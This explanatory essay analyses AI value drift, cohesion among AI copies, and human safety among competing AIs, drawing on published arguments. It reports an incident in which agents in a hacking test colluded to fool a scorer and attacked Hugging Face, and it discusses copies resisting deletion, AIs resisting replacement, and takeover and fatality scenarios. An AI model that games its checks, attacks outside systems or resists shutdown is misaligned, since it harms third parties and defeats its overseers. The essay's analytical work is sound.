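Hanson thinks values normally drift in every lineage, including human ones. Human values have moved steadily away from those of earlier generations, in what looks to him like a random walk with no obvious limit. Individuals and cultures change their values, influence shifts between groups, and some values outcompete others. Hanson expects much of this to happen at roughly the pace of overall social change, so a much faster-growing economy would speed up drift with or without AI. He therefore doubts that people who worry about drift should focus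 on AI in particular. He accepts that some might want a world government to prevent drift, but he considers that too difficult and dangerous for now.

Hanson allows that designers might build AIs that store their values in a small part of the system, with spare copies and protection from changes to the rest of the system. The values of such AIs might drift much less internally, though influence could still shift from one AI to another. Today's large language models have no such separate part.

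Hanson's view describes well what happens when nobody can do much about drift, but it is a weaker guide to AIs that try to prevent it. Unlike human parents, these AIs could test a successor in a thousand simulated lives before creating it, and could keep earlier generations available to ask whether they approve. Hanson also uses the term "drift" more broadly, since he counts changes that earlier people might have endorsed after reflection.

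But every human generation starts with nearly the same genes, much as each of Vo and colleagues' models started as a copy of the same original, and this probably limits how far human values can move. An AI that redesigned its whole mind would remove that limit. It would also have to build its first successors before it had much practice at checking them. If each generation passed on 99 per cent of its aims, about 60 per cent of the original aims would remain after 50 generations. If the AIs then learned to preserve their aims perfectly, they would also preserve whatever had replaced the rest.

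## Whether copies and distant parts of one AI stay united

An AI that never built a successor could still split into separate powers, because it would exist as many copies at once. Each of the four AIs in the opening example runs as about a million copies. If those copies stopped working together, a world with four powers could become one with forty. A singleton could split in the same way, producing a multipolar world without any outside challenger.

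### What a copy means by "me"

Copies of a language model start with the same weights, the numbers that training sets, but then see different things. A copy that has spent a year bargaining with a rival over electricity may trust that rival less than a copy that has spent the year designing chips. They can settle a disagreement like this by exchanging records, since it is about facts.

Conflicts of interest are harder to settle, and copies can have them even when their aims are worded identically. If two copies both want the world to contain more paperclips, they want the same thing, so either would give up its computer if the other could make better use of it. But they would fight over the last computer if each wanted "to keep myself running", because "myself" refers to a different copy each time. So how united an AI is depends partly on what its copies count as themselves.

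| An AI that thinks of itself as | would resist | but might accept |
|---|---|---|
| one running copy | its own shutdown | changes to future copies |
| the weights | retraining | the deletion of any one copy |
| a character, or persona | a change of personality | a move to new weights that keep the character |

A million copies of an AI could share hardware without fighting over which ones kept running if they identified with their weights. But if they identified with a character instead, two copies with the same weights might see each other as strangers once their instructions gave them different personalities.

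### Why competition might favour loyal copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, considered how copies of a human brain running as software would treat one another after they diverged. He argued that competition would favour what he called superorganisms, groups whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the whole. In a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent programs in general and compared such groups to social insects.

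Copies that accept deletion give a company an advantage in rush jobs. A company might make 1,000 copies of its best engineer for one day, then need their computers for something else. If the copies care about their own survival, they may hide, bargain or sabotage the work, and the company has to spend money on guards or compensation. A rival whose copies accept deletion can reinvest that money. Worker bees similarly die defending a hive full of their relatives, and copies of one program are more alike than any two bees.

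Shulman thought superorganisms could increase the risk of something overriding human values, but could also help solve global coordination problems. Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, treats Shulman's paper as support for the idea that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. But the argument could also lead to several superorganisms, each with members who are extremely loyal to it and have no loyalty to the others. The four AIs would then be harder to split from inside, and bargains between them would be no easier.

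Selection also works inside a group. A copy that secretly refuses deletion and keeps copying itself will outnumber the loyal copies, even if the group suffers. Insect colonies limit this problem because most workers leave reproduction to the queen. An AI could similarly let only a few closely watched machines make new copies. Loyalty would then depend on who controlled the copying as well as on what the copies wanted.

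### What about 1,200 agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills, with each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and within days they had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents wrote and did. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research on contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI. Because they had so much material, they used AI tools for much of the analysis, and they say these tools were often unreliable.

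The agents came from several models, so they were not all copies of one AI, but they still cooperated to a surprising degree. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they worked together to fool the automated scorer that would mark their work. They handed out assignments and set rules for vetoing one another's plans. When the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours joined in. The investigators noticed no agents trying to free-ride on the others' work, although agents did prefer jobs that also helped with their own task.

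Some agents behaved like members of Shulman's superorganisms. They ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. But these agents often had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left, and many volunteers thought they had already failed. One agent with a very large budget hesitated, then agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its own chance of passing might already be close to zero.

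The main reason agents gave for joining the attack was to get access to the scorer or information about it, not loyalty. An AI classifier went through the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found this motive in 97 of them, while only 21 mentioned helping their peers, empowering the group or returning a favour. (An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail.) Most of these agents had the same problem and thought the same attack might solve it. That is enough to make agents act together, but only until their problems differ.

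Similarity did make cooperation easier, and the agents had more in common than large groups of humans usually start with. Agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because the same or similar AIs were working on similar tasks. Two agents also invented the same kind of mailbox about five hours apart, apparently without the second knowing about the first.

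The agents also came into conflict. Some overwrote shared files that others had asked them to leave alone, and one announced a risky plan but gave the rest only about 40 seconds to object. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment in which agents put themselves at risk removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, because the experiment might have made the agent fail. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 agents published keys and together sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. At least one other agent refused to join the attack because it thought the activity was malicious.

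The way the agents addressed one another hints at how they saw themselves. They chose separate names and called the others "peers", and one agent treated another, which had exactly the same task, as its predecessor. This fits the first row of the table better than the second. But the agents needed names to send messages, so the names alone are weak evidence of how a copy would react if someone retrained its weights.

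We can't tell from this incident how much unity copies have by default. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, and some agents may have treated requests from others as instructions. Most of the agents also stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, less than four days after the main message board opened. They had time to divide up work and argue about it, but groups of copies didn't have time to develop different aims through years of separate experience.

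### How far one mind can stretch

The agents could reply to one another in seconds, but a round-trip message between Earth and Alpha Centauri takes almost nine years, and one between Earth and a colony 1,000 light-years away takes 2,000 years. Millidge argues that light-speed delays limit how large a single mind can be, because a mind that has to consult all its parts before it finishes a thought must think more slowly as it grows. He estimates that a mind filling a swarm of solar collectors around a star would have one thought every few minutes.

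The parts would keep making decisions while they waited for answers. The table shows how many decisions a part would make on its own before an answer could reach it, assuming one decision a second.

| Distance between the parts | Time for a question and answer | Decisions made alone |
|---|---|---|
| opposite sides of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | none |
| opposite sides of a swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | about 2,000 |
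| Earth and Alpha Centauri | 8.7 years | about 275 million |
| Earth and a colony 1,000 light-years away | 2,000 years | about 63 billion |

Inside the solar system, an AI could work like a company whose branches handle daily business and consult head office on anything important. A branch at Alpha Centauri would have to decide almost everything itself, including how to respond to an attack. Millidge therefore thinks an AI would need to send a successor it trusted to act alone. How far the AI's power could spread would depend on how well it could pass on its aims to the successor and how fast the successor's aims diverged.

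The rate at which aims diverge could limit how far one AI can spread and stay united. Suppose a colony's aims drift from its founder's by 0.01 per cent a year, and each correction from the founder fully realigns them. News of the drift has to reach the founder before a correction can be sent back. If the founder will tolerate a gap of at most 10 per cent, the round trip can take up to 1,000 years, so colonies can be up to 500 light-years away. If aims drift ten times more slowly, the limit becomes 5,000 light-years, which encloses 1,000 times as much space.

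This assumes that the colony obeys. A colony that has drifted may reject the correction, just as an AI that wants paperclips would refuse to start wanting staples. If it always refuses, the 10 per cent gap opens after 1,000 years, however near the colony is. The founder may have changed too, so a colony ordered to return to its original aims might find that it has kept them better than the founder has, and neither would have an independent judge to ask.

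Millidge compares rogue parts of a very large mind to cancer cells, and aligning those parts to the body's defences against cancer. These defences can be stronger in larger animals, since whales have many times more cells than humans but do not get cancer many times as often.

The comparison fits a million copies in one data centre better than it fits colonies. A body's immune cells can reach a tumour quickly, but an AI on Earth would need at least 1,000 years to reach a colony 1,000 light-years away. A tumour also usually dies with its host, whereas a rogue colony would have its own star and could keep reproducing after its founder was gone.

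Specialisation could hold nearby parts together. Millidge expects the members of a large mind to become as specialised as liver cells, which would make it hard for them to survive alone. But a probe sent to another star would have to mine, build, defend itself and copy itself with no help from home, so the parts that travel farthest would be the most capable of independence.

Unity could also be temporary. Millidge mentions slime moulds, whose cells live separately much of the time, join to reproduce and then disperse. Groups of AI minds might similarly merge for one project and separate afterwards. It would then be hard to say how many powers there were, because the number would keep changing.

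### The case that values can last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman take almost the opposite view in *AGI and Lock-In*. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values and to build institutions that pursued them for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. If that is right, Millidge's limit could be so distant that it hardly matters, because colonies whose aims never drift could stay united without communicating.

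They argue first that writing preserves a law but not the judgement of the people who wrote it, whereas a computer could preserve a whole mind for later generations to consult. If copies were kept in many places, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

Copies also allow an AI to correct errors. Suppose it keeps three copies of a file, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a particular error. It compares them and accepts whatever at least two agree on. The vote goes wrong only if two or three copies are wrong together:

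3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

The chance of failure drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 3 in a million. Five copies would reduce it to about 1 in 100 million.

The AI must also repair the losing copy after each vote. If the 1 in 1,000 chance applies every day and the AI repairs nothing, each copy has a 63 per cent chance of being wrong after 1,000 days. A majority vote then has about a 69 per cent chance of being wrong, which is worse than relying on one copy. With a repair every day, the chance of any failed vote in 1,000 days is only about 0.3 per cent.

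Preserving a large archive would take a substantial but manageable amount of extra storage. A contributor to the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-In* used an error rate for ordinary computer memory to estimate what it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) intact for a billion years. The answer was five copies of every bit at each of five sites, or 25 times the original storage. Someone else asked whether an AI that used 96 per cent of its storage for backups would lose to its rivals. It probably wouldn't, because it would need to protect only a few crucial files this heavily, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

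Even with perfect storage, an AI has to learn about the world, and learning can change what it wants. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that if AIs resemble humans, whose values are spread across many habits and intuitions, new experiences might sometimes shift their aims. They think an institution could guard against this, for example by having AIs check one another's decisions or by restarting an AI from an earlier version. A cautious institution could also keep its AIs away from questions on which they behaved unpredictably. They conclude that such an institution could, more likely than not, eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to.

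They argue that this is feasible but don't predict that anyone will do it. For the full claim of stability, they also assume that one institution has military and economic dominance at some point and wants to keep it. They agree that competition among several powers could in practice prevent lock-in. A dominant institution can repair every copy and avoid awkward questions for a thousand years, while competition might force one of four rivals to answer them within a week.

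Competition could also help by favouring AIs that check their copies carefully. Random errors might slowly change an AI's values, but they might also split it into quarrelling factions that a united rival could defeat, much as cancer weakens an animal. Careful checking would then be an advantage, at least if it used fewer resources than the quarrels would.

### Why a vote can't settle what a value means

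The three-copy calculation assumes that the copies' errors are independent. If one error in ten comes from a flaw that all three copies share, the vote fails at least once in 10,000 votes, more than 30 times as often as before. Adding more copies would not help, since every new copy would have the same flaw. Radiation and broken disks mostly cause independent errors, but copies of one mind often make the same mistakes in reasoning because they tend to find the same bad arguments convincing.

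One reader of *AGI and Lock-In* gave the example of a civilisation that has locked in the aim of producing as much happiness as possible. One of its AIs finds what looks like a proof that a new design produces twice as much happiness from the same resources. The design actually produces something else, but the proof contains a mistake that every AI in the civilisation is prone to make, so all the checkers approve it. The stored words are unchanged, but the civilisation has stopped pursuing what they originally meant.

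Something similar happened on a much smaller scale in the July incident, when the agents spent days trying to get round a check that did not exist. They believed that OpenAI's scorer would use their records to check how they had reached each answer. The agents had taken this belief from a research paper about the test, so the mistake did not necessarily come from similar weights. Their constant exchange of messages still did not correct it.

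Identical copies of an AI risk making the same mistake everywhere. A civilisation could reduce this risk by repeating its reasoning under many different conditions, or by asking several kinds of AI to review it. But checkers that differ enough to catch one another's mistakes may also differ enough to disagree about what the values require, so varied copies have more ways to split into factions.

Alternatively, a very conservative civilisation could forbid the questions. It could confine most AIs to narrow jobs, let a few work on technology, and allow none to do anything resembling ethics. Even a defender of the lock-in argument called this a bad idea. It would also be hard to maintain, because new technology raises ethical questions, such as whether a digital copy of a person counts as a person. Two colonies could answer such questions differently even if neither had any errors in its files.

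### Self-copying probes

Astronomers had a version of this argument about self-copying space probes. Frank Tipler argued around 1980 that an advanced civilisation could fill the galaxy with such probes, and that since we see none, nobody else is out there. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a wise civilisation would stop anyone from building them, because they might never stop multiplying.

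If probes double in number with each generation, about 38 generations are enough to put one at each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of containing an error that makes the new probe ignore its instructions. Any particular probe is almost certainly free of such errors, because it is at most 38 copies removed from the original. But filling the galaxy takes about 275 billion copies, so there is roughly a 24 per cent chance that at least one probe ignores its instructions.

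Voting could nearly eliminate this risk if the errors were random. If each probe carried three copies of its program, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, the vote would fail about three times in a billion billion. The chance of even one rogue probe in the galaxy would be less than one in a million. This is a strong argument against the view that random mutation is inevitable. But voting would not prevent a probe from copying its program perfectly and then learning something that leads it to reinterpret its orders.

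A rogue probe's effect would depend on how fast it multiplied and what it used for materials. In 2019, Duncan Forgan modelled a case in which some probes mutate into predators that consume the others. He used equations that biologists apply to animals such as foxes and rabbits, and found that the predators would not generally eliminate their prey from the galaxy. One civilisation's probes would then have become two competing populations. But these equations leave out planning, and intelligent prey could redesign themselves or agree on a common defence.

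### When an AI can't rely on its own parts

If a singleton expanded too far to keep its colonies loyal, it would create a multipolar world. The split might be peaceful, and it might go unnoticed for centuries, because news from a colony 500 light-years away takes 500 years to arrive.

Treaties would also become less reliable. If A has 1,000 colonies and each is 99.9 per cent likely to keep A's agreement with B, there is only a 37 per cent chance that all of them will. B might manage to deal with one rogue colony, especially if A helped. But B would also have to work out whether the colony had really drifted or whether A had ordered the attack and blamed it on drift. The two could agree in advance that each would pay for damage done by any of its colonies that drifted, which would remove much of the benefit of lying.

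An AI that knows all this might decide not to expand. Millidge points out that it gains nothing by sending a probe that will end up pursuing other goals. If a loyal colony is worth 100 to the AI and a colony that strays is worth nothing, sending the probe is worthwhile if it takes few resources. If a colony that strays will become a dangerous neighbour, worth minus 300, the AI should send the probe only if it is more than 75 per cent sure the colony will stay loyal.

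That calculation changes if a rival is about to claim the same star. If the rival's colony would be just as dangerous, the AI would lose 300 by staying home, so it does better to send a probe, even one with only a small chance of staying loyal. A singleton could wait until it had learned to build colonies it trusted. Competing AIs that waited would lose the stars to rivals less worried about what their colonies might become.

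## Whether humans would have a safe place among competing AIs

A stable division of power among AIs would not be enough to make humans safe, because the AIs could keep every treaty with one another even if no humans were left alive.

Safety could also take several forms. Humans might merely survive, perhaps in a shelter on a planet that AIs had otherwise covered with factories. They might have a small, secure holding, such as the Earth and its sunlight, that stronger powers left alone. Or they might have a real share of the future, with a say in how the AIs used a sizeable part of all the resources within reach. The Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so a tenth of the Sun's output would be about 220 million times as much as humans would get from keeping the whole planet.

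### Having some AIs on our side

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether humans would be safer with one superintelligence or with many. Suppose each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values agree with humanity's. If a single AI takes over, humans have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large number of AIs share power, about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the second world, because humans would almost certainly have some powerful AIs on their side.

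If what matters is a share of the future, a world with divided power is on average as good as one with undivided power, since a certain tenth of the future is worth as much as a 10 per cent chance of all of it. Dividing power only removes the risk of getting nothing. Whether it also makes humans more likely to survive depends on how many friendly AIs they need.

| Humans survive if | One AI | Four AIs | Twenty AIs |
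|---|---|---|---|
| at least one AI is aligned | 10% | 34% | 88% |
| at least half are aligned | 10% | 5% | under 0.001% |

If one aligned AI is enough to protect humans, having more AIs makes humans safer. If at least half the AIs must be aligned, having more makes humans less safe when each AI is unlikely to be aligned, because reaching half becomes very unlikely. This no longer holds when each AI is likely to be aligned. With a 60 per cent chance of alignment for each AI, at least half of 20 would be aligned about 87 per cent of the time.

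The table also assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others', like separate rolls of a die. But developers train their systems on much the same text with similar methods, so one mistake could misalign all of them. If the AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, humans have the same 10 per cent chance with 20 AIs as with one.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that humans might have influence even among mostly unfriendly AIs, as small states do when they join coalitions. Suppose four AIs each hold 24 per cent of the world's power and humans hold the other 4. If the AIs split into two pairs, each pair has 48 per cent, and whichever pair humans join becomes the stronger one. Both pairs then have a reason to offer humans something for their support.

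### Trading with AIs that don't care about us

Humans might also be safe because they are useful. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that today's law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. An AI is its owner's property, and if it shares 40 per cent of the owner's goals, the owner will want to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The AI then has a reason to resist, which gives humans a stronger reason to shut it down.

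In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gets 3,000 if both leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, since a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. They also doubt that giving AIs a right not to be shut down would be enough. Humans couldn't credibly promise to honour it as AIs grew more capable, and the AIs' gains from it would mostly be losses for humans.

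One proposal would give AIs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then sell a vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. If each side gains 3 from every exchange, its total passes 5,000 after 1,667 exchanges. An attack would end the exchanges, so both sides do better by trading. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter them.

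The result depends on patience more than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They say that caring less about later exchanges would generally only increase the number needed. But if an AI values each exchange at 99.9 per cent of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 to it, and it does better by attacking. To do better by continuing the exchanges, it would have to value each one at more than 99.94 per cent of the one before.

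Fear could also start a war that neither side wants, because attacking is still the best response to an attack. If trade is worth 6,000 in total, a side should trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50 per cent. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83 per cent. More valuable trade therefore makes peace more robust but doesn't guarantee it.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence from human conflicts to link trade to peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These cases suggest that trade can restrain people who dislike each other, but they are weaker evidence about AIs because both sides were human and neither could cheaply replace the other.

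### What humans would have to sell

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could still have something to sell even if AIs were better than them at every task. They rely on the principle of comparative advantage, by which each party gains from trade by doing the work for which it gives up the least other output.

Suppose an AI can produce either 1,000 chip designs or 10 repairs in an hour of machine time, and a human can produce either one design or two repairs in an hour. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 100 designs for every repair it does, while the human gives up only half a design. If the AI trades the human 10 designs for each repair, the AI saves 90 designs per repair, and the human gets 20 designs an hour instead of making one.

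Competition among AIs would help humans here. A single buyer could offer barely more than half a design for each repair, but several AIs bidding against one another might push the offer towards 100 designs.

But Yudkowsky points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the principle assumes the human worker will still be there. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the hay they ate. Europeans who reached America often gained more by taking the land than by trading with the people who lived on it.

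In the repair example, suppose the land and energy that keep the human alive could instead run a machine that does 10 repairs an hour. An AI that took that land and energy would get 10 repairs an hour, instead of the two it could buy from the human.

Human workers could lose out even if nobody stole anything. If an AI could afford to pay the value of up to 10 repairs to rent a plot of land for an hour, it could outbid a human tenant who earned the value of only two in that time, and the tenant would have to leave. A human who owned the land could live well on the rent. In the long run, a human's safety would depend much more on owning property than on being able to work.

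Salib and Goldstein agree that if human labour became worthless, AIs would again do best to seize what humans own. Trade in resources alone would protect humans only until AIs owned the resources. But Salib and Goldstein expect human work to stay valuable for longer than many people think, partly because an AI's time may be worth so much that it prefers to leave its least valuable tasks to humans.

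A student dissertation by Wu (2022), *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, concludes that humans would be safer with several competing AIs than with one. In its worst case, however, the AIs first enslave humans because they are useful. Once the AIs no longer need humans, they stop caring whether famine or disease wipes them out. Humans might therefore survive for a while by being useful, but they still wouldn't be free.

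### Sharing a law with AIs

Property can protect people only if something protects their property. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compares the problem to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to sell and needs neighbours who respect her property, but they don't have to share her values. Hanson suggests that if robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, humanity's "retirement income" could buy a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich universe.

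In the terms used above, this is a secure small holding, because law could let humans keep what they had, but most of the future would still go towards the AIs' aims. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, argues that AIs that wanted what humans want would be far better. It compares the gains from trading with the world economy to those from an economy devoted above all to pleasing humans.

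It's also unclear why strong AIs would enforce the law for weak humans. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay written in response to Hanson, describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. It gives two reasons the strong might keep this commitment even if they aren't kind. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to persuade a majority to join in, and risks punishment if someone reports the plan. A successful robbery also makes people wonder who will be next.

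Both reasons are stronger when power is spread widely. With four equal AIs, a plotter needs only two partners for a majority. If each partner has a 10 per cent chance of exposing the plan, it stays secret 81 per cent of the time. With 100 equal AIs, the plotter needs 50 partners, and the plan stays secret only about 0.5 per cent of the time. It is easier for a small group of powers to hold one another to their promises, but also to agree to rob everyone else.

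Whether a robbery makes others fear they will be next depends on who the victims are. If AIs robbed everyone whose name began with S, nobody would feel safe, but if they robbed only humans, every AI could treat humans as a special case and still feel safe. The essay therefore recommends having a wide range of machines and human–machine mixtures under the same law, so that there is no obvious line at which the law could stop applying.

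### Whether AIs and humans would fight

Humans with some military power might bargain for their safety instead. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein analyzes bargaining between AIs and humans using Fearon's theory of why bargains fail. He thinks war between the two is especially likely because AI abilities are hard to measure and can grow quickly.

He adds a third problem: limits on war often depend on similarity. Two countries can agree not to bomb each other's cities because both have cities. An AI may have no cities or civilians for humans to spare in return. Goldstein suggests giving AIs territory or a vote in democratic institutions, partly to create some similarity. He also recommends measuring AI abilities better and capping their growth.

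His analysis covers AIs about as powerful as humans. He says such models would not apply to dramatically stronger AIs, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills.

Even so, humans might be able to bargain for survival with very little power. In Fearon's model, the largest share of the prize an AI would concede to avoid a war equals the humans' chance of winning plus the AI's losses from fighting, measured as a share of the prize. If each were one-millionth, the AI would concede up to two-millionths of the prize. If the prize is the Sun's output, that is more than 4,000 times the sunlight that falls on the Earth. But it would be hard to make the AI keep its promise, because the humans' chance of winning and the AI's likely losses would both shrink as it grew stronger.

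### The cost of leaving the Earth alone

In his essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky argues against the hope that superintelligences would spare the Earth because it is such a small part of the solar system. If AIs surrounded the Sun with collectors, leaving a gap that let sunlight through to the Earth would lose them about 0.000000045 per cent of the energy they could collect. The same share of Bernard Arnault's wealth, which is $170 billion in Yudkowsky's example, is about $77. AIs might not give up even that little energy, just as Arnault might not give a stranger $77 that he could easily afford.

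The small amount of resources needed to keep humans alive matters only if the AI wants them to survive. Yudkowsky points out that if it did, the size of the solar system would hardly matter either. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five-millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

He also doesn't expect AIs to stop seeking more once they have enough. A company that built an AI content with one solar panel in the woods would consider the project a failure and build a more ambitious AI. Even a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor to serve it.

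Ryan Greenblatt agrees that AIs with complete power and no reason to protect humans would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of building industry. But in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he argues that even a very weak reason to keep humans alive could be enough to prevent this. He thinks keeping them alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, which would reduce the resources they would eventually have by well under a billionth. Keeping people only as software might reduce those resources by a trillionth.

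He thinks there is about an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. They might care a little themselves, or expect someone else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward them for it. He also thinks a slight motive would not be enough about 20 per cent of the time, which leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that the motive exists and is enough. Including deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to kill people, he estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative.

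One reader of the notes put the chance that AIs would care even a little about humans at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The reader argued that AIs would value living humans in the right way only if alignment had mostly succeeded, in which case they probably wouldn't have taken over. An AI whose training had gone slightly wrong might instead fill its computers with simulated people who praised it. So Greenblatt and his critics largely agree about what an AI would give up by sparing humans, but disagree about how likely it is to want to, even weakly.

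Protecting humans could require a much greater sacrifice if AIs were competing, and Greenblatt lists competition as one way a slight motive could fail. An AI that owns everything loses almost nothing by waiting a day. But if two equal AIs double their industry every month and one pauses for a day to protect humans, it permanently falls about 2 per cent behind. Its share of the total drops from 50 per cent to 49.4, a loss of more than 1 per cent of its holdings and over ten million times Greenblatt's billionth. If both paused for the same day, neither would fall behind.

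Competing AIs could also make human survival more likely if they could trade with one another. If sparing the Earth meant giving up only a billionth of the available resources, a single AI that cared about humans could give the others some of its own share in exchange for leaving the planet alone. With 20 AIs that each had an independent 10 per cent chance of caring, the chance that at least one would care is 88 per cent. An AI that made this trade could be blackmailed, since its rivals would know that it cared about something fragile.

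### Why the AIs might leave humans out

All of these hopes give humans, or an AI that cares about them, some part in the AIs' bargains. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claims that humans would have no such part. He thinks 20 superintelligences with different aims would naturally cooperate with one another but not with humanity. Their agreements might depend on reading one another's code, which humans can't reason about reliably.

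Humans also have no code for an AI to inspect, so an AI that promised to protect them could not verify their promise not to shut it down. On this view, even if AIs had obeyed human law for years, humans would have little protection, because AIs that found law useful could write new laws that left humans out.

Ruthenis, in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that AIs wouldn't need to read each other's code to ally against humans. Powerful groups that hate each other often combine to exploit weaker ones, and Ruthenis thinks the main reason is that they communicate more with each other than with the weaker groups. For example, a clever tribe might try to play two colonial powers off against each other. But the two powers meet far more often than either meets the tribe, and at each meeting they can learn about its scheme and make each other a better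 offer.

AIs would have a much greater advantage. If a human parliament took a week to approve an alliance, two AIs making one proposal a second could exchange about 600,000 proposals before the vote.

Suppose four AIs each hold 24 per cent of the power and humans hold the other 4. Two of the AIs could ally with the humans and attack the other two. Assume that the alliance's chance of winning equals its 52 per cent share of power, and that if it wins, its two AIs end up with 48 per cent each and the humans keep their 4. Each allied AI then gets an average of 0.52 × 48, or 24.96 per cent, before counting the damage from the war. If the four AIs divide the humans' share instead, each gets 25 per cent for certain. Even AIs with no loyalty to one another would therefore prefer to take the humans' share, although the humans hold the balance of power.

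That calculation leaves out any AI that cares about humans. One commenter on the essay thought Ruthenis had attacked a weak version of the opposing argument. In the stronger version, some AIs are partly aligned with humans and therefore with one another, so they form a natural coalition. The other AIs can form a rival coalition, but its members have less in common. The commenter compared the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War.

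The two also disagreed about history. In Ruthenis's example, the colonial powers combine against the tribe. The commenter replied that real colonial powers spent much of their time fighting one another, and that local peoples chose sides. In North America, the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and the commenter thought their choice of allies probably mattered. When Ruthenis asked how often such peoples ended up better off, the commenter did not claim that they generally had.

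Other cases fit Ruthenis's account better. In 1900, eight powers, including Britain, France, Germany and Russia, sent troops to put down the Boxer Rebellion in China. Fourteen years later, Germany was at war with the other three. European governments also divided most of Africa, largely without going to war with each other over it, and their rivalry in Europe did not protect the people whose land they took.

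Siam kept its independence partly because Britain and France both wanted a neutral country between their empires, though it had to give up a lot of territory. So competition can sometimes preserve a weak neighbour. But colonial powers often needed local workers, guides and soldiers, which gave the people they ruled some bargaining power. AIs might not need such help from humans, who would then lack that bargaining power.

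Good coordination among the AIs could help or hurt humans. The AIs could easily agree to take what humans have, but they could also agree to pause their expansion together, so that each would lose almost nothing by sparing humans. If they coordinated badly, they would find it harder to combine against humans, but each would lose more by sparing them while racing the others to expand. Either way, humans are much safer if at least one powerful AI wants them to live.

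### Harm from AIs that aren't hostile

A war between AIs could kill humans even if none of the AIs wanted to harm them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of such a conflict, even if many of the AIs were aligned. They accept that if AIs fought often enough, humans might be safer taking a one-time risk on a single AI.

Suppose a world of many AIs has a 1 per cent chance each year of a war that kills all humans. Their chance of surviving falls below 10 per cent after about 230 years, so over any longer period humans would do better with the lone AI from the thought experiment. If the yearly chance of such a war is one in 10,000, that drop takes about 23,000 years.

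AIs at war might have little reason to avoid damaging things that only humans need, such as clean air and farmland. Greenblatt adds that failed attempts to seize power could kill many people. More rogue AIs would make it more likely that at least one would gain from causing mass deaths, for example by starting a pandemic.

Humans might also lose control without any war or crime. In 2025, Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AIs take over these roles, the organisations lose a reason to keep people content, even though each replacement may look sensible.

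Suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on human wages. A general strike would be a disaster for it. If AI-run companies later provide 97 per cent of its revenue, the government can ignore the same strike. People may still have the right to vote, but they have lost one way to make the government respect the result.

Competition makes this harder to stop, because a company or country that kept people in charge out of principle might fall behind. MacInnes and Patell debated a similar pressure on states at the 2025 workshop.

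Humans' share of the world's wealth could shrink to almost nothing even if everyone obeyed the law. Suppose humans start with 90 per cent of the wealth, and their holdings grow at 2 per cent a year after spending. AIs start with the other 10 per cent, reinvest everything and grow at 10 per cent a year. After about 29 years, the AIs have as much wealth as humans. After a century, humans are about seven times as rich as at the start but hold less than half a per cent of the total.

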